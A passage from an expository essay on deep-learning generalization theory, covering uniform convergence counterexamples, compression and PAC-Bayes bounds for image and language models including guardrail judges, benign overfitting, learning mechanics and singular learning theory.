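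The test error fell roughly as 1/√m. To build the bad sample, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. This sample again has the same distribution as the original, but the network's accuracy on it was 0%, even with about 60,000 points. Plots showed that the decision boundary generally ran between the spheres, as it should, but bulged out near each training point far enough to take in the nearest point of the other class, which the network therefore misclassified.

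They conjecture that large networks in general generalize because the boundaries they learn are simple on a large scale, and that uniform convergence fails because these boundaries have tiny irregularities around the training data. The evidence for this is limited. When they gave the outer sphere a radius of 2, the network made no mistakes on either the test data or the constructed sample, so the argument against uniform convergence no longer applied.

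Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure to a missing or small output bias, a constant added to the network's final output. They study the limit of infinite width, where training has an exact formula. Without an output bias, moving a point to the other sphere multiplies the output by the ratio of the two radii. This ratio is positive, so the output keeps its sign and the network gives the point its old label. An output bias adds a correction that depends on which sphere the point moves to. If the bias is small, the correction is too weak to change the sign near training points, where the output is large. The failure disappears with a larger bias or enough training data.

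They conclude that the failure comes from this dataset and from the network's tendency to rely on a point's direction rather than its distance from the centre, so it may not be relevant to realistic data. This is a good reason not to assume that image classifiers fail in the same way, but it doesn't affect the linear theorem, which proves that uniform convergence can fail for a learner that generalizes well. That it also fails for the networks people use in practice is still a conjecture.

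### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler model

In the linear example, the trouble comes entirely from w₂. If we set w₂ to zero, the classifier still does well on new data, and it has so few weights left that a uniform bound for it can be tight. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this kind of observation into a general method. They apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate Q and deal separately with the differences between Q and the learned model h. On average over samples,

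E[R(h) − R̂_S(h)] = E[R(h) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R̂_S(Q)] + E[R̂_S(Q) − R̂_S(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The first term is how much worse h does than Q on new data, and the last is how much worse Q fits the training sample than h does.

One of their examples is a contrived learner that takes long strings of bits and labels them all correctly, except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. It makes no training mistakes, and the flipped strings almost never come up. But it mislabels every string in a sample made up of them, so uniform convergence fails as before.

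To build the surrogate, they forget the first k bits of each training string and average over the classifiers the learner would have produced if those bits were redrawn at random. Each training string could then have any of 2^k beginnings, so the surrogate misclassifies the string's exact opposite only about once in 2^k tries. With 1,000 training strings of 1,000 bits each, forgetting 24 bits per string is enough for their theorem to limit the average gap to about 0.3 percentage points.

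The method uses uniform convergence for part of the explanation and other arguments for the rest, so it doesn't contradict Nagarajan and Kolter, who show that no uniform bound can cover the original model in their examples. How much the method explains depends on the surrogate. Negrea and colleagues warn that the equation becomes a tautology if the surrogate ignores the data altogether or is identical to the learned model. Their other example is linear regression, where the surrogate is the model that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. In both examples they know exactly what the learner memorized. To build a similar surrogate for a deep network trained on photographs, someone would first have to find out which memorized information to remove.

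### One-sided bounds

Another reply is that a one-sided bound is enough, because we only need to know that a model isn't much worse than it looked on the sample. The error rate of h_S is near 1 on the flipped sample S′ but near 0 on the true distribution, so R(h_S) − R̂_S′(h_S) is about −1. A one-sided bound allows this, since it only limits how far the difference can rise above zero. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to one-sided bounds.

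In their linear example, a one-sided bound is easy to prove. Every model in the class has a population risk close to zero, so that risk can't be much higher than the model's risk on any sample. But this proof assumes what we wanted to explain. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) makes the related point that one-sided uniform convergence always follows once we have shown that a method's error approaches the best possible. A one-sided bound is useful only if we can prove it without first showing that the models are good.

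The usual tools don't provide a one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, become two-sided in effect when standard methods are used to transfer them from a randomized network to an ordinary one. In the linear example, one of these methods cannot give a bound below about 22%, even when the true error is nearly zero.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* instead proposes comparing only models that make no errors on the sample. The classifier h_S gets everything in S′ wrong, so it is excluded when S′ is the sample. This restricted comparison is still a standard form of uniform convergence, and it suits networks that fit their training data perfectly.

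Margin-based bounds face a further obstacle. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) considers linear problems in which the classifier with the largest possible margin generalizes well. It examines bounds that are proportional to a power of 1/γ, where γ is the margin, and that also hold for a certain related distribution. It proves that about half the time, such a bound stays above a fixed constant even for this classifier, so a large margin alone can't explain why the classifier does well.

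### What the result leaves untouched

None of this affects held-out certificates, because each concerns a single frozen model, and the chance of drawing that model's bad sample is negligible.

Uniform convergence can also give useful bounds for compressed or randomized versions of a network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier bounds of this kind, such as Dziugaite and Roy's, may have succeeded because compressing or randomizing a network suppresses the part that memorized noise. Such a bound is still as good a certificate for someone who deploys the modified model, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model generalizes. In their linear example, they show that no uniform convergence bound can complete the explanation. Nagarajan adds that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

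### A bound based on what the network has learned

In 2026 a new theory claimed to overcome these difficulties for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own complexity, based on its features, meaning the outputs of each layer on the training data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with some simplifications, their bound is

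test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/m) · Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) · r_{l−1} ),

where the sum runs over the layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the features entering it. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which those features vary appreciably.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its inputs vary in only five directions, the layer adds 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 to the sum instead of a million. For five such layers and 60,000 examples, the formula gives about 0.9, compared with 9 if we count every weight. Whether such a bound is vacuous would still depend on the constants, but unlike the spectral-norm bounds, it need not grow with the size of the weights. In Li and Xu's experiments, their measure of complexity fell as networks became larger, and training reduced the effective dimension of the features.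 If this holds widely, it would help explain why larger networks often generalize better.

The theory doesn't overturn the 2019 result. The linear classifier has a million inputs and is trained on 1,000 examples, so even if its inputs varied in a single direction, the formula would give √(1,000,000/1,000), or about 32. The bound is useful only where the features are compressed, which Li and Xu argue is often the case in real networks.

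The theory also does not yet provide a certificate. The version of the theorem that holds without further conditions depends partly on the unknown data distribution. A second version uses only the training sample, but it holds only if the sample shows accurately enough which directions matter in the whole population, and the paper leaves open how to verify this. As an explanation, the theory has the advantage of connecting the generalization gap to something a network learns from its data, which could differ between true and random labels. But the bound takes the compression of the features as given. The evidence that training produces this compression is so far experimental, and a full explanation would also have to show why it does.

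## Do bounds for language models certify, explain, or both?

Andrew Gordon Wilson's group at New York University makes the strongest claim that one bound can both certify and explain. They compute compression bounds, which certify a network from its training error and the length of its description, and they argue that the short description also explains why the network generalizes. Since 2023 they have extended these bounds from image classifiers to language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

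### The case for compression

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, needed a way to describe a trained network in very few bits. They draw the starting parameters θ₀ and a matrix P at random, from a seed that anyone can reuse, and train only a short vector w:

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

The network may have millions of parameters, but training can move it only in as many directions as w has entries. They then round each entry of w to one of a few values and store the results in a code that uses fewer bits for the more common values. Their best network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes to describe, about as much storage as 60 words of plain text, and had a certified error of 11.6%.

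Lotfi and colleagues base their explanatory claim on experiments in which they changed the data or the architecture. They compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, with a fully connected network that had the same number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the lower bound. When they shuffled the pixels, it lost this advantage and had the higher bound. When they shuffled the labels, every bound for both networks was 100%. They also found that networks designed to respond consistently to rotated images compressed better than ordinary ones when the data contained rotated digits. They conclude that compression alone can explain many facts about generalization.

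Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, develops this into a general argument. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. His example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty of the form Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of the jth power and γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on higher powers, so they contribute much only if they are needed to fit the data. Given points on a straight line, the fitted curve stays close to that line, but the same model can also fit pure noise exactly.

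The polynomial therefore behaves much like the networks that fitted random labels in 2016. Rademacher complexity gives a poor bound for it because the class can fit noise. A compression bound depends on the solution training finds, so it can be small when the polynomial fits the line and large when it fits the noise. Wilson concludes that deep learning did not require rethinking generalization, since PAC-Bayes and compression bounds had covered such cases for decades.

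This is a good reply to the view that deep networks contradict learning theory. It is less complete as an account of why networks generalize, because it does not show why training finds compressible solutions. Wilson suggests that flat solutions, whose parameters can change a little without hurting performance much, are easier to compress and take up more of the parameter space in larger networks. He also cites experiments in which networks with randomly drawn parameters, kept only if they fit the data, generalized about as well as trained ones. But he regards it as an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

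### The tightest numbers explain the least

Lotfi and colleagues computed three kinds of bound in the 2022 paper, all at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Random starting point | Starting point trained on another dataset | Starting point trained on part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
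| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The numbers in the last column are the most useful as certificates, but Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that these numbers explain very little. When they trained the starting point on part of the data, the best description of the remaining step contained almost no information, so the bound was little more than a held-out test of the starting point.

Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as a sign of how tight these bounds can be. That number works well as a certificate, but it comes from the last column, so it can't support the explanatory claim. The bound that covers all of training is 58.2%. It might explain generalization, since it is well below the 90% error of random guessing and varies with the structure of the data, as an explanation should. But few people would deploy an image classifier with only that guarantee.

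The middle column is a compromise. The CIFAR-10 bound of 35.1% starts from a network trained on ImageNet, and it is valid because nobody used the CIFAR-10 examples to train that network. The bound helps explain why adapting the network to CIFAR-10 did not cause overfitting, but it assumes that the ImageNet network is useful.

### From documents to tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a loss of b bits means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2ᵇ equally likely tokens.

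This setting creates two problems for a bound. Tokens in the same document are not independent, and the loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved the first problem by counting each document as one example, and the second by mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. If guessing has weight α and there are V possible tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α).

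A training set contains far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be extremely compressible. The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch in a compressed form. They combined the random subspace of the 2022 paper with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. These are the results for the version with 124 million parameters, in bits per token:

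| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace and LoRA combined | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the first three bounds are non-vacuous. They were the first such bounds for the pretraining of large language models. The best one limits the model's uncertainty to that of a choice among about 4,500 of some 50,000 tokens. It also certifies that the model's top guess is wrong at most 96.4% of the time.

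Among the compressed models, the one with the lower bound also has the lower loss on new text. But the ordinary model, whose bound is vacuous, predicts much better than any of them. It is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The certified models often write ungrammatical text. Proving that they generalize a little is a real mathematical result, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary model generalizes so well.

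Lotfi and colleagues also report that the bounds improve with model size, which they take to disprove the claim that larger models are just better at repeating their training data. Their table contains little evidence of this trend. For five models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 11.95 to 12.12 bits and did not fall steadily with size. They had tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so the larger ones could probably have done better.

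Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Their proof uses martingales, which are sequences of random quantities whose next change has an expected value of zero given everything so far. The tokens may depend on each other as long as each step compares a token's loss with its expected loss in that context. The bound is

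average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ√([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/2m),

where m is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the loss after mixing in some guessing.

Larger samples allow much longer descriptions. The researchers used a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens and publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA models, with each parameter rounded to between 2 and 4 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 billion bits at 2 bits each, which makes the square root in the bound about 0.2. If the loss can vary by 18 bits, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of about 15 bits for random guessing. The bounds required no change to how the models were trained, and these models write good text. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models used in practice.

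The quantity on the left, however, is the model's average loss when we keep every context in the training text and draw a new next token for each, not its loss on new documents. If the text contains "the camera recorded a large" followed by "seabass", the bound covers what would happen if the next word had been "trout". It doesn't cover contexts that never appeared in the text, which will include most users' requests.

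Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the quantity is still informative. Many different tokens can follow the same context, so a model that had only memorized the text would do badly when those tokens are redrawn. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This second argument is weaker than the first because GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

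### Twenty tokens per parameter

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and computed it for Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For a model with N parameters of b bits each, trained on D tokens, their bound is

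expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap, with C ≈ (N/D) · b · ln 2.

Here Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) is the penalty for mixing in some guessing, and the quantization gap is the extra training loss from rounding the parameters. The expected loss is that of the rounded model, again averaged over training contexts with the next token redrawn.

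They give a typical example with 3 bits per parameter, 50,000 possible tokens and C = 1/9. The four terms after the training loss are then, in order, about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. On the training text, the model behaves as if it were choosing among 7 tokens, and the bound guarantees that it does no worse than choosing among 45.

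The largest term is essentially the parameter count divided by the amount of data. A bound of this kind gave a margin of 608 for a network with a billion parameters and 60,000 examples. It works for Pythia because the training data has 20 tokens for each parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, the model can store only 0.15 bits for each token of its training text. Its loss on that text is still about 2.9 bits per token, so memorized tokens can account for only a small part of its correct predictions.

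This seems to be the best example so far of a result that both certifies and explains. Rounding its parameters to a few bits changes the model only slightly, so the certificate covers something close to the original. The result also explains that the gap is small because the model has too little room to overfit. This explanation applies to other models with at least as many tokens per parameter, including ones not yet trained, but someone has to check for each model that rounding does little harm.

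The bound explains only why the gap is small, though. If we trained the same model on random tokens, C would be the same and the gap would still be small, but the training loss would be about 11 nats. The parameter count therefore doesn't explain why a model can reach a training loss of 2 nats on real text. That depends on regularities in language and on how training finds them.

The guaranteed gap does get smaller with scale, as the paper's title claims, but most of it stays the same. Finzi and colleagues tested models of 70 million parameters and up, leaving out the largest, with 12 billion, because it failed to round properly. At the 4 bits per parameter they used, the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2 nats at every size. According to their fitted curve, the term with Σ falls from about 0.3 nats at 70 million parameters to about 0.1 at 7 billion, and the quantization gap shrinks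 too.

They have another argument that it should eventually shrink much further. Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the current model as a code, and both train on each token as it arrives. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model. The total cost is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the cost of sending the text with the finished model leaves an estimate of how much information the model contains:

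information in the model ≈ Σₖ [loss on token k when it arrived − loss on token k after training].

For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count. The information per token would therefore fall as models grow, even at a constant 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate is larger than the parameter count for all the Pythia models, and would become smaller than the parameter count at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

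This approach is weaker as a certificate because the subtraction is not rigorous. A valid upper limit on the information in the model would require a lower limit on the number of bits needed to send the text using the model, and the finished model gives only an upper limit on that number. The approach makes progress as an explanation by connecting the gap to the shape of the training curve, but Finzi and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why the model contains so little information. If the loss had fallen more slowly during training, the same calculation would have given a different answer.

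### Testing the claim on safety judges

The safety judges of Lamb and colleagues are a good test because the same models appear with adaptations of very different lengths. In November 2026, they reported certificates for five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks with 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. They bounded both the error rate and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), giving 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss.

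Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning gave vacuous bounds in all 40 combinations. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the LoRA adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. Even at 0.8 million bits, the penalty is 1.8 nats per example, so the certified error would be above 80% for a judge that made no training mistakes. The most compressed adaptation, the kind in the 80-bit example, had the tightest certificate in every combination. On BeaverTails, its certified error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model.

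Across five kinds of adaptation, the order by description length matched the order by certificate in 39 of the 40 combinations. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the adaptation matters more for the certificate than the size of the base model. This is useful to anyone who wants a compression certificate, but it is weak evidence about what makes a judge generalize. The certificate's formula includes description length, so if training errors are similar, the shorter description must give the tighter bound. The base model adds nothing to that length because it is part of the decoder.

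Test error is the more informative comparison, and it favors the LoRA judges instead. On BeaverTails, the compressed judges' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. Most of this difference existed before rounding, so it comes mainly from tightly limiting how much the judge could change. Using description length to predict which judge would do better on new examples would have given the wrong answer.

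The bound limits the generalization gap, not the error. A LoRA judge might have a larger gap than a compressed one and still make fewer mistakes, because it fits the training data better. Test errors alone can't rule this out. But the LoRA judges clearly did generalize, and the theorem can't explain why, because it allows them an error of more than 80%.

A team could also certify the LoRA judges easily with held-out data. If it set aside 10,000 of the 300,567 BeaverTails examples, Hoeffding's inequality would certify the better judge's error to within 1.2 percentage points of its held-out error. At this sample size, the compression method certifies the worse judge, while holding out a small share of the data would certify the better one. If the compression method has an advantage, it is on the smaller benchmarks, where each labelled example matters more.

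Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, obtained non-vacuous bounds with as few as 100 examples by an even smaller intervention. They took a weighted average of several existing models' parameters, θ = α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ, and learned only the weights αᵢ. The certified gap doesn't depend on the size of the models, and the method worked for language models as large as Mistral-7B. As with the judges, the bound shows that a small final step did not overfit, but it doesn't explain why the models were worth merging.

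### Does compressibility cause generalization?

Compressibility might cause generalization, or regularities in the data might cause both. Compressibility might also matter mainly because it lets us prove something that would be true without it.

The theorem partly supports the first view. If a model has a low training error and a short description in a code fixed in advance, it will very probably do well on new data, whatever else is true of it. The theorem doesn't show that models that generalize must be compressible, and Lotfi and colleagues make no such claim in the 2022 paper.

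The length of a network's stored file can't be the cause of its generalization. Suppose we add random noise to the tenth decimal place of every parameter in a network that generalizes. Its predictions barely change, but its exact parameters now take far more bits to describe. A defender of the compression view would say that we should look for the shortest description of any network that behaves nearly the same. This is a good answer for the Pythia models, where rounding adds only about 0.1 nats to the loss, but not for GPT-2, where the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits and the ordinary one 4.35. Lotfi and colleagues recognize this difficulty and leave open whether the performance of a compressed network can be used to bound that of the original.

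The experiments with shuffled pixels and labels don't settle whether compressibility explains generalization either. Shuffling the labels makes a network less compressible and worse on new data, but it does this by destroying regularities in the data, which could affect compressibility and performance separately. A better experiment would change compressibility while keeping the data fixed. The comparison of safety judges comes close to this, and the less compressible judges had lower test error.

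Zhang and Louis raise a further doubt about the 2022 bounds. They argue that a measure of complexity should respond to the amount of training data, but the KL term, which measures the network's compressed size, hardly changed with it on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. This objection may be less serious than it looks, because Zhang and Louis held the number of trainable directions fixed as the training set grew, while Lotfi and colleagues choose the number that gives the best bound. Fixing that number also fixes most of the compressed size, so any change in how hard the data are to fit has to appear in the compressed network's training error.

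The evidence is strongest for the modest view that compressibility makes generalization provable. Compressibility also explains the absence of overfitting when a model has only a few bits for each training example, as with the 80-bit judges or the Pythia models, because the model's description is then too short to allow overfitting. For models with long descriptions the theorem gives no explanation, and many of them generalize anyway. Even for compressible models, a tight bound requires a prior that favoured good models from the start, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved. When the prior favours short descriptions, this means that some short description happened to fit the data well. The bound can't explain why real data and trained networks have this property, which is an empirical question.

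### Certifying the representation instead

The October 2026 bounds of Göring and colleagues use a network's representation, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer, instead of description length. They add up three terms: nearest-neighbour error, disagreement with the network, and sensitivity to missing training data. To measure these for a network trained from scratch, the researchers divide the training data into five parts and train five more networks, each without one of the parts. They measure the first two terms on the part each network was missing, and the third by comparing these networks with the final network on unlabelled images. The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these errors or disagreements occurs, so adding the limits on all three gives a bound on its error.

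Besides the 12.4% certificate for CIFAR-10, they obtained a 44.6% certificate for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Both certificates cover the ordinary, uncompressed network. When the representation came from a network already trained on other data, they certified the nearest-neighbour classifier itself. With representations from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, this classifier had a certified error of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet.

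These bounds depend much more on what a network has learned than on its size. ResNet-18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, had a bound of 20.1% on CIFAR-10 after training on ImageNet, and 65.8% with random parameters. Two versions of DINOv2, with 304 million and 1.1 billion parameters, had almost the same bound on ImageNet. The separate terms of a bound can also help locate a problem. In some settings, test error rises and then falls as networks grow, a pattern known as double descent. Göring and colleagues found this pattern in the disagreement between the network and its nearest neighbours, which suggests that the problem is in how the last layer uses the representation rather than in the representation itself.

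The proof, however, relies on held-out data. Each of the five networks was not trained on some of the labelled data, so we could count its mistakes there. This would normally give a tighter bound than adding the nearest-neighbour error to the disagreement, because a network can disagree with its neighbours and still be right. Using the representation makes the certificate worse, so its value must be in the explanation.

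The evidence there is better than for compression because it includes an intervention on the proposed cause, the grouping of images by class. But the nearest-neighbour error is measured on held-out images, so a low error already means that the representation generalizes. Even if the network does well on new photographs because it places them near training photographs of the same class, we still need to explain why training produced a representation that does this for photographs it never used. The experiments also involved only image models with at most 1,000 classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

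## What do theories of training explain without giving guarantees?

Compression bounds assume that training finds solutions with short descriptions. Some researchers instead study the training process itself. They try to calculate what typically happens, exactly in simple models and approximately in realistic ones, rather than prove a worst-case bound.

### Fitting noisy labels at almost no cost

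In linear regression, a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. If there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. Of these, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. The resulting model can still predict new data almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting.

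Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Each has one strong feature x with variance 1 and a million weak features with variance 0.00001 each, all independent. The label y is the strong feature plus noise with variance 0.25, so no model can have an expected squared error below 0.25.

The weak features of any two examples are almost unrelated, because there are so many of them. The model can therefore correct its prediction on one training example through the weak features with hardly any effect on the others. Their total variance is 10, so correcting an error of r adds about r²/10 to the sum of squared weights. The weight w on the strong feature then minimises

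w² + (1/10) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)².

This is ordinary regression with a small penalty on large weights. The solution is about 1,000/(1,000 + 10), or 0.99, where the true value is 1.

On new data, the missing 1% adds about 0.0001 to the squared error, and noise in the estimate of w adds 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. The memorized noise adds 0.25 × 1,000/1,000,000, which is another 0.00025, because it is spread over a million directions that a new example barely shares. The total is about 0.2506. The result is very different if we change the weak features:

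| Weak features | Variance of each | Learned weight w | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.2506 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.08 |

In the second row, the noise has too few directions to spread over. In the third row, the weak features are strong enough to absorb the signal as well as the noise.

Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and two colleagues worked out the general condition in 2020. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the data covariance, meaning the variances of the inputs along their main directions, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. With n examples, the extra error due to noise is, up to constants,

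σ² (k/n + n/R_k), where R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Here k, the number of strong directions, is the smallest value for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n·λ_{k+1}. R_k is an effective number of weak directions, and equals the actual number if they all have the same variance. Overfitting is therefore benign when there are few strong directions and far more weak ones than examples, provided that the weak ones don't have enough total variance to absorb the signal. If the variances fall as 1/i², the noise stays harmful no matter how many examples there are.

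This is a good explanation by the standards set out earlier, because it identifies a property of the data that determines the outcome and that people can estimate without measuring test error. It also shows that a small generalization gap is not always what needs explaining. In the first row, the training error is zero and the gap is 0.25, yet the model is close to optimal.

### Learning mechanics

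Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Some cases are exactly solvable. If a network's parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, its output is nearly f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). With squared loss, training is then linear regression with the gradients as features, and researchers can predict the average test error accurately.
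2. Very large networks approach simple limits. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, they grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered.
3. Simple empirical laws describe aggregate quantities. For example, test loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, data or parameters, although nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents in advance for realistic networks.
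4. Researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate.
5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same random input.

The second experiment shows why the first line of evidence is not enough. A network that stays close to its starting point does not develop new features, so the linear theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly notes that each theory in the field holds under its own assumptions and does not cover some phenomena.

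Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Physicists make the same choice when they use the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure in a tank but doesn't rule out rare arrangements of molecules that would produce a different pressure.

One example concerns sharpness, here the largest curvature of the training loss. Near a minimum with curvature a, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the curvature typically rose during training and then hovered near 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. The curvature at the end of such a run therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which is a reason to be cautious about treating low sharpness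 as a cause of generalization.

### Choosing a learning rate for a large model

Finding a good learning rate for a large model by trial and error takes a lot of compute. Learning mechanics offers a way to find that rate using a small model instead.

A hidden unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs have a size of about 1 and the weights start out random with a typical size of 1/√n, the terms partly cancel because their signs are random, and the sum has a size of about 1. The changes made by training don't cancel, because the Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η in whichever direction pushes the sum the same way. One step therefore changes the sum by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 in a network of width 256 and about 8 in one of width 8,192, where the change is about eight times the sum's original size.

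The remedy is to set η = η₀/n for these layers. A team can tune the learning rate at width 256 and divide it by 32 for width 8,192. Other layers need their own rules, and the final layer's initial weights have to be smaller than usual, or the features stop changing as the width grows. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, at several widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard rules, but stayed nearly constant under μP, as the theory predicts. But the theory is about infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why μP works so well at practical widths. It also doesn't predict how many mistakes the large model will make.

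### Has the theory been useful?

Some AI safety researchers think this record is too limited to justify such a confident title, because learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found. They accept learning-rate transfer as an exception, but argue that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. The short calculation above gives some support to this objection, although we would also hope for simple derivations from a good theory.

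Their other main criticism is that learning mechanics can't be used to audit a particular network, because it isn't meant to identify the algorithm the network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They leave questions about meaning to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and hope to give that field firmer foundations. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. One defender adds psychology as the counterpart of testing a model's behaviour. If physics helps biology and biology helps psychology, then learning mechanics could eventually help people evaluate models. That is a reasonable hope, but the comparison isn't evidence that it will happen.

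Another reply is that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the missing part may be a theory of the data. Critics answer that the random-label experiment of 2016 had already shown that the data matter, and that generalization also depends on the learner, since some systems can't generalize from any amount of data. The linear example supports both sides, because its result depends on the data covariance and on the tendency of gradient descent to find small weights.

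### The volume of good solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the volume of parameter space in which the loss is close to its minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the volume with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues above.)

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many changes to the parameters leave the predictions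 the same.

The theory applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over parameters and reweights it according to how well each setting fits the data. After n examples, the weight it gives to the region around a solution with average training loss L is roughly

exp(−nL − λ ln n).

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.095 and λ = 120. With 10,000 examples, the exponents are about −1,460 and −2,055, so the learner strongly favours the simple solution. With a million examples, they are about −100,700 and −96,700, and the learner favours the complicated one because there is now enough data for its lower loss to outweigh its higher λ.

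The term λ ln n is approximately ln(1/p), where p is the prior mass of parameters with a loss within 1/n of the minimum. PAC-Bayes bounds include the same kind of quantity as a penalty, but singular learning theory also predicts the error itself. For large n, the learner's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n.

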